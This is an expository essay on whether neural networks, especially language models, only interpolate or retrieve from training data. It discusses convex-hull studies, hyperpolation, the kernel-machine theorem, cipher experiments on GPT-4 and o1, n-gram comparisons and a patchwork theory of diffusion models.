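A deflationist who says that models only handle questions similar to their training data could make the claim more precise with a definition from geometry. *Interpolation* means estimating a value between known points, and extrapolation means estimating one beyond them. If models can only interpolate, they should fail on questions that lie beyond the training data. Testing this requires a rule for deciding which questions lie between the known ones, and the standard definition gives surprising results for images and text.

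### Inside the rubber band

Imagine a board with a nail for each training example and a rubber band stretched around all the nails. The area inside the band is the *convex hull* of the nails. In three dimensions the band becomes a tight plastic wrapping. Nobody can picture the shape in a hundred dimensions, but the definition stays the same. The convex hull of the points x₁, …, x_N consists of all their weighted averages,

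α₁x₁ + … + α_N x_N,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. In the strict sense, a model interpolates when the new point lies inside the hull and extrapolates when it lies outside.

Suppose each point records a person's height and weight. A new person whose height and weight are each unremarkable can still lie outside the convex hull of the training examples if she is unusually heavy for her height. A point lies outside the hull exactly when some weighted sum of its measurements is more extreme than the same sum for every training example. Adding measurements creates more ways to combine them, and so more ways for a new point to fall outside.

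Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use a theorem by Bárány and Füredi to show how quickly this happens. The theorem is about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull of N earlier points if N is above

2^(d/2) ÷ d,

and almost certainly falls outside if N is below it. At d = 100 the threshold is about 1.1 × 10¹³, or eleven trillion examples. This figure is only an illustration, because the theorem describes a limit and real data don't fill a ball evenly. But 100 dimensions is very few, since even a tiny colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072.

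Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images, using an image-recognition network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network turns each photograph into 512 numbers, called features. They chose 10, 20 or 30 features at random and counted how many of 100,000 test images fell inside the hull of a million training images.

| Source of the features | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
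|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 90% | 26% | 1% |
| Same network with random weights | 91% | 30% | 3% |
| Random combinations of pixels | 81% | 48% | 22% |

Adding features can move images out of the hull but never into it, because a weighted average that matches an image on all 512 features also matches it on any 30 of them. So at most about 1 percent of the test images can lie inside the hull in the full feature space, and training the network did not bring more of them inside.

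Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, got the same result on two smaller collections, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10. Every test image lay outside the hull of the training images. For CIFAR-10, this was still true when each image was represented by the 64 features that a trained network computes just before it picks a category.

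Image classifiers work well on photographs outside the convex hull of their training data, so the claim that neural networks succeed only by interpolating, in the strict sense, is falsifiable and false. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that position relative to the hull does not predict how well a model generalizes.

This gives inflationists very little support, because almost everything lies outside the hull. For example, a prompt of twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can be written as a million zeros and ones, with a one marking which token occupies each position. Every prompt is then a corner of a million-dimensional cube. No corner is a weighted average of other corners, so every prompt that isn't an exact copy of a training prompt lies outside the hull. Even a lookup table that ignores commas would count as extrapolating when given a prompt that differs from a training prompt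 only by a comma.

A point's distance from the hull is more informative than whether it lies outside. In CIFAR-10, Yousefzadeh found that the farthest test image was about 3,500 units from the hull. The hull is 13,621 units across, and two training images are 4,838 units apart on average. Random points would have been much farther from the hull. He therefore distinguishes moderate extrapolation, within the scope of the training data, from extrapolation beyond that scope, where a network trained on CIFAR-10 may classify a handwritten digit as a cat with high confidence. He admits it is hard to say exactly where the scope ends.

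### A limit drawn at the hull

Some deflationists still treat the convex hull of the training data as a limit on what language models can do. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, argue that a model can't produce valid scientific data for a task beyond its "novelty horizon". A task is beyond the horizon if it requires extrapolation outside the hull, causal reasoning that the learned correlations don't encode, or information from after the training cutoff.

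Kimuya and colleagues tested this with a short-circuit experiment in which diodes limit the voltage. A language model wrote programs to generate the readings, first from basic facts about the circuit and then from the full experimental procedure. The generated readings matched the real measurements poorly. The real ones departed from Ohm's law by about 0.006 ohms because instruments are noisy, while the generated ones departed by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, practically zero. With the full procedure, the generated readings also all fell below 0.3 volts, so they missed the range where the diodes take effect.

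These are real failures, but the hull doesn't explain them. Kimuya and colleagues place ordinary Ohm's law inside the hull because it is common in textbooks, and place their circuit outside because its combination of physics and measurement is rare. But how rare something is doesn't determine whether it lies inside the hull. If text behaves at all like images, a textbook exercise with new numbers lies outside the hull too, and models solve those. A simpler explanation for the suspiciously exact readings may be that the program calculates resistance from voltage and current. The three values then agree perfectly unless the programmer adds separate noise to each, which a student could easily forget to do.

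The condition about causal reasoning is also hard to apply before a test. If a model succeeded, someone could say that the correlations had encoded the reasoning after all. Only the condition about dates is easy to check in advance.

### The same images in a smaller space

Whether a point lies between others depends on the space used for measuring. If three towns lie along a winding mountain road, a driver going from the first to the third passes through the second, but a straight line between the first and third on a map may miss the second by miles.

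Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) makes this objection to Balestriero and colleagues in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. He trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then tested whether fewer numbers could describe the activity of the 128 units in the last layer before the output. He used an autoencoder, a second network that compresses the 128 values into a few numbers and then reconstructs the 128 values from them. When he fed the reconstructions back into the original network, eight numbers, or even four, were enough to preserve its accuracy.

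In these compressed spaces, the vast majority of test images fell inside the hull of the training images, so the networks were interpolating by the definition Balestriero and colleagues had used. More accurate networks also tended to need fewer dimensions.

Bonnasse-Gahot then argued that the hull was the wrong test. With sixteen dimensions, about half of the test images fell inside it, so he could compare those images with the rest. The distance to the nearest training image best predicted a correct answer. The networks usually classified an image correctly if it was just outside the hull but close to a training image, and made more mistakes on images inside the hull but far from any training image. The pattern was stronger in better networks, though with some measures of distance it didn't hold for the weakest ones.

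This is decent evidence for a deflationary claim about closeness, because accuracy could have stayed level as distance grew. But it comes from small classifiers that choose among ten categories, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens and may need far more dimensions.

A bigger worry is that he measured distance in a layer near the network's output. Images that the network will classify as sevens lie close together there because the network treats them alike. A network that really adds, and whose last layer represents only the sum, would place "3 + 5" right next to "2 + 6". Someone who measured distance in that layer could say that the network had answered the first question by finding the second, even though it had added the numbers. Distances between pixels or between the words of a prompt avoid this problem, but they often miss the similarities that matter, since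 two photographs of the same cat can differ in most of their pixels.

### Interpolation along a learned surface

Chollet uses "interpolation" in a looser sense. In *Fundamentals of ML*, a chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*, he points out that almost none of the possible 28-by-28 grids of grey pixels look like a digit. Those that look like digits form a smooth, connected surface called a manifold. Moving along this surface can turn one handwritten digit into another through images that all look like digits, whereas averaging the pixels of two digits usually produces a smudge. Chollet thinks natural data in general, including language, have this structure. A network learns an approximation of the surface and handles new cases by relating them to training examples nearby on it.

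In the loose sense, then, interpolation is a kind of generalization. Chollet instead distinguishes "local generalization", which interpolation provides, from the "extreme generalization" people show when they cope with situations unlike any they have met. He attributes the latter to abstraction, reasoning and common sense, and tells readers to expect only "crude interpolation between its training samples" from deep learning.

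The interpolation account predicts that performance will fall with distance from the training examples, and that denser examples will improve it. But the relevant surface is the one the network has learned, and few people know its shape before they see what the network gets right. This leaves them as free to explain a result afterwards as the word "similar" does. Chollet tried to avoid this problem with puzzles whose rules were unpublished.

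A narrower version of the claim can be tested directly on language models. If models simply interpolate between inputs, the probability of an output for a blend of two inputs should lie between its probabilities for the originals. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) reports an experiment that blended the vectors representing two different inputs and fed the blends to six models. In about 20 percent of cases, the results deviated too far from this prediction to fit simple interpolation. This counts against straight-line blending in the input space, but not against interpolation along a curved surface, because nobody had specified where such a surface would run.

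### Leaving the surface

The philosopher Toby Ord proposes a third category that might still have some content. His paper *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) divides the region outside the convex hull in two. Suppose all the nails lie along a single line drawn across the board. Estimating a value on the line between two nails is interpolation, estimating one on the line past the last nail is extrapolation, and estimating one off the line is what Ord calls *hyperpolation*. More generally, hyperpolation is estimating a value outside the *affine hull*, the smallest flat space, such as a line or a plane, that contains all the data.

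It sounds impossible to learn anything about a direction in which the data never vary, but Ord gives an example in which it isn't. Suppose someone measures the height of a pond's surface along a straight line and finds that it follows

f(x) = cos √(x² + 400).

The 400 in cos √(x² + 400) looks arbitrary, but it could be y² on the line y = −20. The full formula would then be cos √(x² + y²), which describes circular ripples spreading from a point. This formula is simpler than the one for the line alone, which is a reason to believe it.

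In the same example, applying the ripple formula and copying the nearest measured point give different heights at the centre of the ripples, where x and y are both zero. The formula gives 1, while copying gives cos 20, or about 0.41. A researcher could train a network on the line alone and see which height it gave there. If a retrieval account had been specified in advance as copying the nearest point, 0.41 would support it and 1 would refute it.

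Ord's strict definition is sensitive to noise, though. If one nail is slightly off the line, the affine hull becomes the entire board, and nothing on the board requires hyperpolation any more. Large, noisy datasets will often fill their space in this way. Ord asks whether the zero thickness matters in practice, and suggests extending the idea to curved surfaces. For example, the positions of mobile phones lie close to the surface of the earth, and hyperpolation would mean predicting a position well above or below it. But then whether a prediction counts as hyperpolation again depends on which surface someone chooses.

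Whether a system is interpolating also depends on which data count as known. Ord discusses systems that turn a photograph into a short film. Relative to the photograph, this is hyperpolation, since a still image has no variation in time. But the systems learned from many films, and relative to those, they may only be interpolating. The same ambiguity arises when a language model works out a new rule from three examples in a prompt, after training on many texts in which people work out rules from examples.

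Ord suspected that AI systems lacked deep creativity because they were bad at hyperpolation. In 2024 he could point out that general-purpose models had apparently produced no new results in mathematics or science, but they have since done so. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture even resembles hyperpolation, because it treats Erdős's grid as the simplest member of a family of structures with more and more dimensions. The resemblance is informal, since nobody had defined a space of proofs and shown that this one lay outside the known part.

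### Are all trained networks kernel machines?

A theorem from 2020 seems to support the retrieval account without any argument about hulls. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos proved that networks trained in the standard way are approximately *kernel machines*, which answer a new question by comparing it with every training example. For an input x, a kernel machine computes

a₁K(x, x₁) + … + a_N K(x, x_N) + b.

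The kernel K measures how similar two inputs are. The weight aᵢ determines how much example i counts and in which direction, and b is a constant. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020), Domingos says this method "simply memorizes the data" and uses it directly for prediction. He told the University of Washington, in *Uncovering secrets of the black box* (2020), that deep networks were not as unintelligible or revolutionary as people had thought.

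The proof relies on the fact that in gradient descent, each adjustment that reduces a network's errors on the training examples also changes its answers to other inputs. Correcting the network on a training example xᵢ will change its answer to another input x a lot if the two answers depend on the weights in much the same way, but barely at all if they depend on quite different weights. The *tangent kernel*, Kₜ(x, xᵢ), measures this similarity at time t in training.

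The network's final answer to x is its answer before training plus all the changes that the training examples caused along the way:

f_final(x) = f_initial(x) − (1/N) Σᵢ ∫ Lᵢ′(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt.

Here Lᵢ′(t) is the rate at which the error on example i grows as the network's output for that example increases. A large value means that example i has a strong influence on how training corrects the network. The formula expresses the trained network's answer as a sum over training examples, in which examples more similar to x, in this special sense, count for more.

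The formula only roughly matches the definition of a kernel machine, because its weights aᵢ and constant b depend on the input x, as Domingos acknowledges. In a true kernel machine they are the same for every input. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence hard to interpret, and point out that the network's rate of change at each moment of training is exactly a kernel machine.

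Domingos also assumes infinitely small training steps. In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) show that the steps used in practice differ enough from this ideal path to cause significant errors. They derive an exact formula for ordinary steps, but it generally gives a separate kernel machine for each step. Combining these into one requires the network to start with the same output for every input, along with other conditions that they say standard classifiers meet.

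Neither criticism defeats the argument, since approximations can be useful and Bell and colleagues repaired much of it. The source of the similarity measure matters more for deflationary accounts. Domingos's kernel is built from the network's own weights as they change during training, so it already contains whatever the network learns.

A claim about a fixed kernel would be riskier. In one well-studied approximation, the tangent kernel hardly changes from its value at the start of training. Course notes from the University of British Columbia explain that one can check this by comparing the kernel at the start with the kernel after about a hundred steps, and that in some settings the approximation fails immediately. Windows on Theory's *A blitz through classical statistical learning theory* (2021) notes that with a fixed kernel and fixed data, extra computation can't usefully improve performance,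 whereas deep networks often improve with bigger models or longer training on the same data.

A network that is a kernel machine can still find a general rule if it learns its kernel. Courtois and colleagues trained a network to detect whether the middle pixel in a row of 64 lay between two marks. Copying the answer from the most similar row doesn't solve this task, because rows that are equally close to a given row can have different answers. They trained the network on 1,024 examples with plain gradient descent, as Domingos's theorem requires. It then classified all 2,016 possible rows correctly, and they concluded that it had found an optimal algorithm.

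In a harder version, a network had to fill in the spaces between successive pairs of marks. Courtois and colleagues designed the network so that it could implement the correct procedure. If each layer was wide enough, it learned the procedure from rows with 10 marks, and then made errors of about one in ten million on rows with 20. But small changes to the design stopped it from learning the procedure. A more conventional network, trained to fill in two-dimensional outlines, scored 99.8 percent on ordinary test shapes but only 51 percent on a much more convoluted one.

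Courtois and colleagues interpret these failures as support for Domingos's view that networks merely interpolate between known examples. The failures show that networks often fail to learn a simple rule that they could have represented. But the theorem didn't predict which networks would fail, because it applies equally to them and to the network that solved all 2,016 rows.

### How to square 10 by looking it up

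"Retrieval by similarity" can mean little if anyone may choose the similarity measure after seeing the model's answer. For example, suppose a model has seen the squares of 1, 2 and 3, and correctly answers that the square of 10 is 100. A deflationist wants to show that the model retrieved this answer from its three examples.

Let f be whatever function the model computes, here f(x) = x². Define the similarity of two inputs as

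K(x, x′) = f(x) f(x′),

and give each example the weight

aᵢ = f(xᵢ) ÷ (f(x₁)² + f(x₂)² + f(x₃)²).

This is a legitimate kernel machine. Its weights don't even depend on the question, so it meets the definition better than Domingos's does. The examples have squares 1, 4 and 9, and the sum in the denominator is 1 + 16 + 81 = 98. For x = 10, the machine computes

100 × (1 + 16 + 81) ÷ 98 = 100.

So the model has "retrieved" the square of 10 by comparing it with 1, 2 and 3.

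The same construction works for any function f that isn't zero on all the examples, not only squaring, because the sum over examples cancels the denominator and leaves f(x). If the model had answered 37, the deflationist could have picked an f with f(10) = 37 and described the mistake as retrieval too. The similarity measure alone determines the result, and the deflationist had to know the model's answer to construct that measure.

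By contrast, a rule fixed in advance makes a testable prediction. Nearest-neighbour lookup, which copies the answer of the closest example, gives 9, because 3 is the closest input to 10. Extending the straight line through the last two examples gives 44. The model's answer of 100 refutes both rules as hypotheses about it.

The kernel above would also have been a real hypothesis if someone had proposed it before seeing any answers, but if they wrote it down afterward, it would only describe those answers. With f(x) = x², the kernel is (xx′)², and a machine that uses it can only produce multiples of x². It would do perfectly on squares but could never learn cubes, because no multiple of x² gives 1, 8 and 27 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3.

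Economists have a similar problem with the theory that people always choose what they most prefer. If preferences may change freely with the list of options, the theory fits any choices. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) measures a theory's flexibility by generating hypothetical data and checking how closely the theory can fit them. Deflationists could do the same by inventing patterns of success and failure for a model and counting how many their account could accommodate.

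### Choosing the measure and the space first

A retrieval account is testable only if its defenders choose a similarity measure, and the space in which it applies, before they see the results. They might use a program that converts text into vectors, measure the distance from each test question to the nearest training text, and predict that accuracy will fall below 20 percent beyond a certain distance. The program should be separate from the model being tested, so that the model's own processing doesn't affect the measurement. If accuracy stayed at or above 20 percent beyond that distance, the prediction would be wrong.

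*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) defines extrapolation by distance from the training data. For models that have learned their training sequences perfectly, the definition measures how badly they could do on any sequence within a distance δ of those sequences. This uncertainty is zero at δ = 0 and grows as δ increases. Anyone using the definition has to state a distance, though the definition doesn't settle which one is right. It also replaces a yes-or-no question about the hull with the question of how far a model can go before its answers become unreliable.

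Inflationists also have to specify what counts as far from the training data, because someone who wants to credit a model with generalization can always find a space in which the test question is far from all of it. Under the convex hull criterion, almost any question falls outside the training data, so a correct answer about an unfamiliar photograph of a cat counts as extrapolation. If that answer isn't evidence of reasoning, inflationists have to say how far from the training data a question must be before a correct answer is.

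In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) regards the dispute about interpolation as a proxy for one about understanding, made worse by the lack of shared terminology. He suggests looking at compression instead. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he counts a pattern in data as real if its description is shorter than a list of the data and predicts the data much better than chance. A system that only memorizes hasn't found any such pattern, even if it answers every familiar question correctly. On this view, how much a system can store matters a great deal.

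### A table that doesn't fit

A model that is much smaller than its training text can't contain all of it. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 1.6 × 10¹² bits in total, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens of 16 bits each. The text then takes up 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, a hundred times as much as the model. Ordinary text is repetitive, so a good compression program might shrink it to a tenth of its size, but it would still be ten times the size of the model.

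Such a model therefore has to discard most details of its training text and keep what is useful for prediction, so it isn't using a complete table of that text. *Deep Learning with Python* describes the same effect as a practical technique. Limiting how much a network can store forces it to focus on the most prominent patterns, which are more likely to hold for new cases.

The argument depends on the ratio, so it doesn't work for every network. Image classifiers often have far more weights than training examples. Freeborn recounts that researchers found in 2017 that such networks could learn completely random labels for their training images, which requires pure memorization. The same kind of network generalized well when the labels were real. So a network's size doesn't show how much of its training data it has memorized, except that a network too small to store all the data can't have memorized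 all of it.

Deflationists could still claim that a model stores answers to the most common questions and generates the rest, or that it stores blurred versions of many texts. Researchers can also measure how much a model has memorized, which may set a tighter limit on what it stores than counting its bits. Psychologists have had a similar argument about how people recognize, say, a bird. *Exemplar* theories hold that people compare it with many remembered birds, and *prototype* theories that they compare it with a typical one. According to *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (2018), the two kinds of model differ technically only in how many points they store for each category. A retrieval account of language models would be similarly definite if it stated how many items a model stores and how the model compares new questions with them.

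A storage limit can rule out lookup as an explanation for some arithmetic. There are only 10,000 pairs of whole numbers below 100, and a table of their sums would fit easily into almost any language model. But there are nearly 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers. Even at one bit per answer, the illustrative model could store fewer than one in fifty million of their sums. If it reliably added randomly chosen ten-digit numbers without a calculator, it couldn't be looking up the sums, whatever its training data contained.

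The model could still be looking something up. A child who adds long numbers on paper remembers the sums of single digits and applies them column by column, carrying where necessary. This takes a procedure and a table of 200 entries, which covers every pair of digits with and without a carry. A deflationist may call each step retrieval, but this kind of retrieval works on numbers that nobody has added before, so calling it retrieval is no longer a reason to predict that the model will fail on them.

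## Has any theory of recombination or next-word prediction forecast model behaviour in detail?

Someone who knew a child's table of single-digit sums and her rule for carrying could predict her answer to any addition problem, including her mistakes. If she had learned 7 + 8 as 14, she would get every problem that used that sum wrong in a predictable way. A deflationary account of an AI system would have strong support if it could predict the system's behaviour this well. The closest match so far is a theory of small image generators. For language models, researchers have mostly been able to forecast which problems will be harder, and sometimes which wrong answer a model will give.

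### Embers of autoregression

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked in *Embers of Autoregression* what to expect of a system trained mostly on autoregression, the task of predicting each word from the words before it. Biologists reason similarly about Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them months later. It does better on spatial memory tests than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on buried seeds. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classifies this reasoning as computational-level analysis, which starts from the problem a system has to solve and leaves its mechanism open.

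The main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" The same procedure decodes every shift, but shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are far more common on the web than the other 22. A shift of 1 is the obvious choice for explaining the idea, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers.

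A model gets more practice with common ciphers, so McCoy and colleagues predicted that it would decode them better. It also gets more practice with common words, so it should sometimes do better when the input is a probable piece of text. They expected this effect to be weaker than the effect of a probable answer, which they derived from Bayes' theorem:

P(output given input) is proportional to P(input given output) × P(output).

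The first factor measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how probable the answer is as English. Only one answer fits the message, so in principle the first factor is zero for all the others and the second makes no difference. But a trained network's estimates are never exact, so it will give some nearly correct answers a small positive value for the first factor.

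Suppose a message decodes to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" If a model scores "own" as fitting the code a hundredth as well as "owl", but as a thousand times more probable at the end of that sentence, it should favour "own" by ten to one. If it instead scores the fit of "own" at a ten-thousandth that of "owl", it should favour "owl" by ten to one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models should behave as if they multiplied these two numbers, not that they do so.

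They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, telling them the size of the shift and showing them an example. GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of sentences with a shift of 1, 76 percent with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. It scored below 3 percent for every other shift, including a shift of 2, which should be no harder than a shift of 3. GPT-4 also did better when the answer was more probable. With a shift of 13, it decoded 51 percent of ordinary sentences but only 13 percent of improbable strings of words. When encoding text, it got 21 percent of probable sentences right and 11 percent of improbable ones. GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference between probable and improbable sentences when encoding.

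The same pattern appeared in other tasks with one right answer.

| More common task | GPT-4 | Less common task | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of some words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort words in reverse | 32% |
| Sort numbers in descending order | 80% | Sort numbers in ascending order | 82% |

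The web has many examples of multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, because that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Sorting numbers serves as a control for sorting words. In a large web corpus, alphabetical order appears about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but descending numerical order appears only about 1.5 times as often as ascending. The theory therefore predicts a large performance gap between the two orders for words and almost none for numbers, and the results matched that prediction.

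The theory also forecasts particular mistakes. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in ordinary sentences to a similar but implausible one, then encoded the sentences with a shift cipher. When decoding them, both models gave the original, plausible word more often than the correct, implausible one. GPT-4 turned "a bridge of their owl" into "a bridge of their own" and "collaborate with otters" into "collaborate with others". With a shift of 10, which it could hardly decode, it sometimes produced famous quotations, including the start of Hamlet's best-known soliloquy. This makes sense if the model got almost no information from the coded message, because it would then have relied almost entirely on how probable the English was.

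An account on which GPT-4 has a general procedure for shift ciphers would have predicted none of this. But the theory predicts only the direction of a gap, so gaps of 2 points and 79 points would both have counted as successes. GPT-4 did better on the common version in all seven comparisons of task frequency. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, the chance of that would be 1 in 128, but the tasks are too similar for the comparisons to be independent.

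One result contradicted the prediction, because GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, which was by far the most common in the corpus. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have had a different mix of documents. This is an auxiliary assumption that OpenAI could check.

They also say that some tasks are harder for language models, not that models can't do them. Their theory is therefore only partly deflationary, because they trace a pattern of errors to next-word prediction without denying that the model reasons.

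### What happened when models learned to reason

Reasoning models were a natural test, because their later training rewards correct answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the experiments on o1-preview. It did much better than GPT-4 on the cipher, but its accuracy still ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable.

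The gap between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared, perhaps because o1 was getting nearly everything right. The researchers therefore made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. With improbable sentences, it was better at decoding a cipher with a shift of 13 than one with a shift of 12. The researchers also counted the hidden tokens that o1 produced before answering. It formed acronyms from first letters with 100 percent accuracy and from second letters with 99.9 percent, but used far more tokens for the second letters. Token use hardly differed within three of the five pairs of tasks.

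The explanation that perfect scores had hidden the effect led to a new prediction, that the effect would return on harder problems, and it did. But this retest was less risky than the original test, because McCoy and colleagues had allowed for different outcomes beforehand. They wrote that o1's new training might make it less susceptible, but also that o1 might keep the old pattern because it had probably trained on next-word prediction too. A large effect, a small one or none would have fitted one of these remarks. To make a sharper forecast, they would need to say how the size of the effect depends on the amount of each kind of training.

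Later cipher tests gave similar but less clear results. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) used a shift of 12. In its best condition, GPT-4o got 36 percent of natural texts and 20 percent of random ones exactly right, while the other models averaged zero. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a method for writing better instructions, which helped most with the less common shifts. The method also improved weaker reasoning models such as o3-mini on its lowest setting. One suggested explanation is that the instructions told models what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. GPT-4o also often got the positions of "s" and "t" wrong. Mistakes like these could make some shifts harder regardless of how often those shifts appear on the web, so a good retest would have to separate the effect of such mistakes from the effect of frequency. It would also need harder tasks, since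 the strongest models of late 2026 may make too few mistakes on a simple cipher to show any pattern.

### Predicting the next token by counting

Kambhampati's phrase "n-gram models on steroids" suggests a more direct experiment. A researcher can write rules that predict the next token from counts of short sequences in the training text, then measure how often the rules' predictions match a language model's.

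Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, did this with transformers, the kind of network behind almost all large language models. He trained the models himself, so he knew exactly what text they had seen. Most of his experiments used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Each of his 378 rules uses up to seven preceding tokens and can keep a token, ignore it, or let any token stand in its place. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what followed exactly those words in the training text, and another counts what followed "the", any word, and then "dog".

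| Rule | Same top choice as the model, TinyStories | Same top choice, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed rule: use the longest match, up to seven tokens | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| The best-fitting of the 378 rules, chosen separately for each token | 79% | 68% |

The result in the second row is weaker than it looks because Nguyen picked the best rule after seeing the model's prediction. With enough rules, some rule will always match, just as a freely chosen similarity measure can "retrieve" any answer. To guard against this, he checked whether the rules also came closer to the model's full set of probabilities, and they did. He calls his rules "descriptive" and not "explanatory" because they give no way to tell which rule will fit next.

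The first row is a real forecast, but it is much weaker. If the rates applied independently to each token, the fixed rule would match the model's choices for twenty tokens in a row about once in 85,000 attempts, and the best-fitting rules would do so about once in 110.

Nguyen did find one regularity that someone could use to predict when his simple rules would fit. He trained the same model five times, with the training text in a different order each time. Where the five versions gave similar predictions, one of the rules usually fitted them well, even if the preceding words were rare in the training text. No single rule could fit all five versions where they disagreed.

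His rules can't predict the response to a request such as "Write a thirty line poem about mathematics that rhymes", because it has little to do with what usually follows the last seven tokens. He speculates that rules about categories of words might work better, but doesn't propose any. There is also some evidence that transformers aren't naturally suited to counting. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) trained them on text generated by n-gram models with arbitrary probabilities, and they learned those probabilities less well than methods based on counting. If transformers just counted short sequences, they should have excelled at this.

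Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) removed the seven-token limit in *Infini-gram*, which uses a searchable index of 5 trillion tokens. To predict the next token, their program finds the longest run of immediately preceding tokens that occurs in the index and counts which tokens follow it there. Their program is about as close as anyone has come to building the machine that the lookup account describes.

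They tested it on human writing, using 360 billion tokens of reference text that excluded documents overlapping heavily with the test. It predicted 47 percent of tokens correctly, compared with 29 percent for an ordinary 5-gram model. It was right more than 75 percent of the time when the matching run was at least 15 tokens long. These figures measure agreement with human authors, so they don't show how a neural network generates text.

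Blending the index with a neural model improved the neural model's predictions, even for Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, so the network had not captured everything that exact lookup could provide. But when Liu and colleagues used the index to generate text, it was unreliable, even though it could look up exact matches across trillions of words. It sometimes predicted completely irrelevant tokens, which sent the text off course.

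### Patchworks of training images

The most exact theory of recombination concerns *diffusion models*, which generate images. In training, a program adds random noise to pictures and a network learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts with pure noise and cleans it up in many small steps.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, begin with a puzzle. If the network learned its task perfectly, it could never produce anything new. Faced with a noisy picture x, the ideal network asks how likely it is that x started out as each training picture, and uses the answers as weights. Leaving out some scaling, it moves x in the direction

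w₁(x₁ − x) + … + w_N(x_N − x),

where x₁, …, x_N are the training pictures and the weights add up to 1. If x is slightly closer to a certain cat than to anything else, that cat gets the most weight and pulls x towards it. The cat then gets even more weight at the next step. By the end, x is an exact copy of the cat.

Real diffusion models sometimes copy, but usually they don't, so something must stop them from reaching this ideal. Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, an older design for processing images, and identified two constraints. The first is *locality*, which means that what the network does to a pixel at any step depends only on a small window around it. The second is *translation symmetry*, which means that the network applies the same operation everywhere, regardless of a pixel's position in the picture.

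They then derived the best possible network under these constraints. For each pixel, the network estimates where the surrounding window came from by comparing it with every patch of the same size, from every position in every training picture. It then moves the pixel's colour towards the colours at the centres of those patches, giving the closest matches the most weight. The same feedback as before makes the pixel settle on one patch. Pixels far apart settle separately, so one corner of the picture may come from a picture of a cat and another from a picture of a truck. In the finished picture, every pixel has exactly the colour at the centre of the training patch that best matches its surroundings.

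In the simplest example, there are only two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and the window is three pixels by three. The ideal network could produce only those two pictures, but the constrained one can produce any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of its window. A single black pixel on a white background isn't allowed, because eight of the nine pixels in its window are white. A vertical black stripe two pixels wide is allowed, because every pixel in it has six black pixels in its window. The number of allowed patterns grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

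Kamb and Ganguli tested whether their theory could forecast individual outputs. They gave the same starting noise to a trained network and to their formula, which needs no training of its own, and compared the finished pictures pixel by pixel. They used small images of handwritten digits, clothes, faces, and everyday objects and animals. The median r², where 1 is a perfect match, was between about 0.89 and 0.96.

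Diffusion models are notorious for drawing the wrong number of fingers or limbs. The networks trained on clothes produced trousers with three legs and shirts with three arms, and the formula often produced the same errors. In the last stages of cleaning up the picture, the windows are less than about five pixels wide, so whether one part becomes a leg can't depend on how many legs there are elsewhere.

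The theory isn't a pure forecast, because Kamb and Ganguli measured the size of the window in the trained networks. The window shrinks as the picture gets clearer. For one type of network trained on faces, a version of the theory without translation symmetry also fitted better. Kamb and Ganguli plausibly explain that this network can see the whole picture and that faces have eyes and mouths in predictable places, but they give this explanation after the comparison.

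The bigger limitation is that the formula assumes locality, while many modern image generators also use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence one another directly. On a network with attention, the median r² fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for a formula that only copies whole training pictures. In the largest group of cases, the network seemed to form a recognizable object from what the formula rendered as an incoherent patchwork.

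Other researchers doubt that locality is the main explanation for the models people actually use. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) discusses a rival proposal by Lukoianov and colleagues, which attributes the variety of the pictures to statistical properties of the training data. The paper reports experiments suggesting that neither explanation is enough, and argues that each network design produces its own distribution of pictures. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) accepts the patchwork theory for convolutional networks but treats a universal theory as an open problem.

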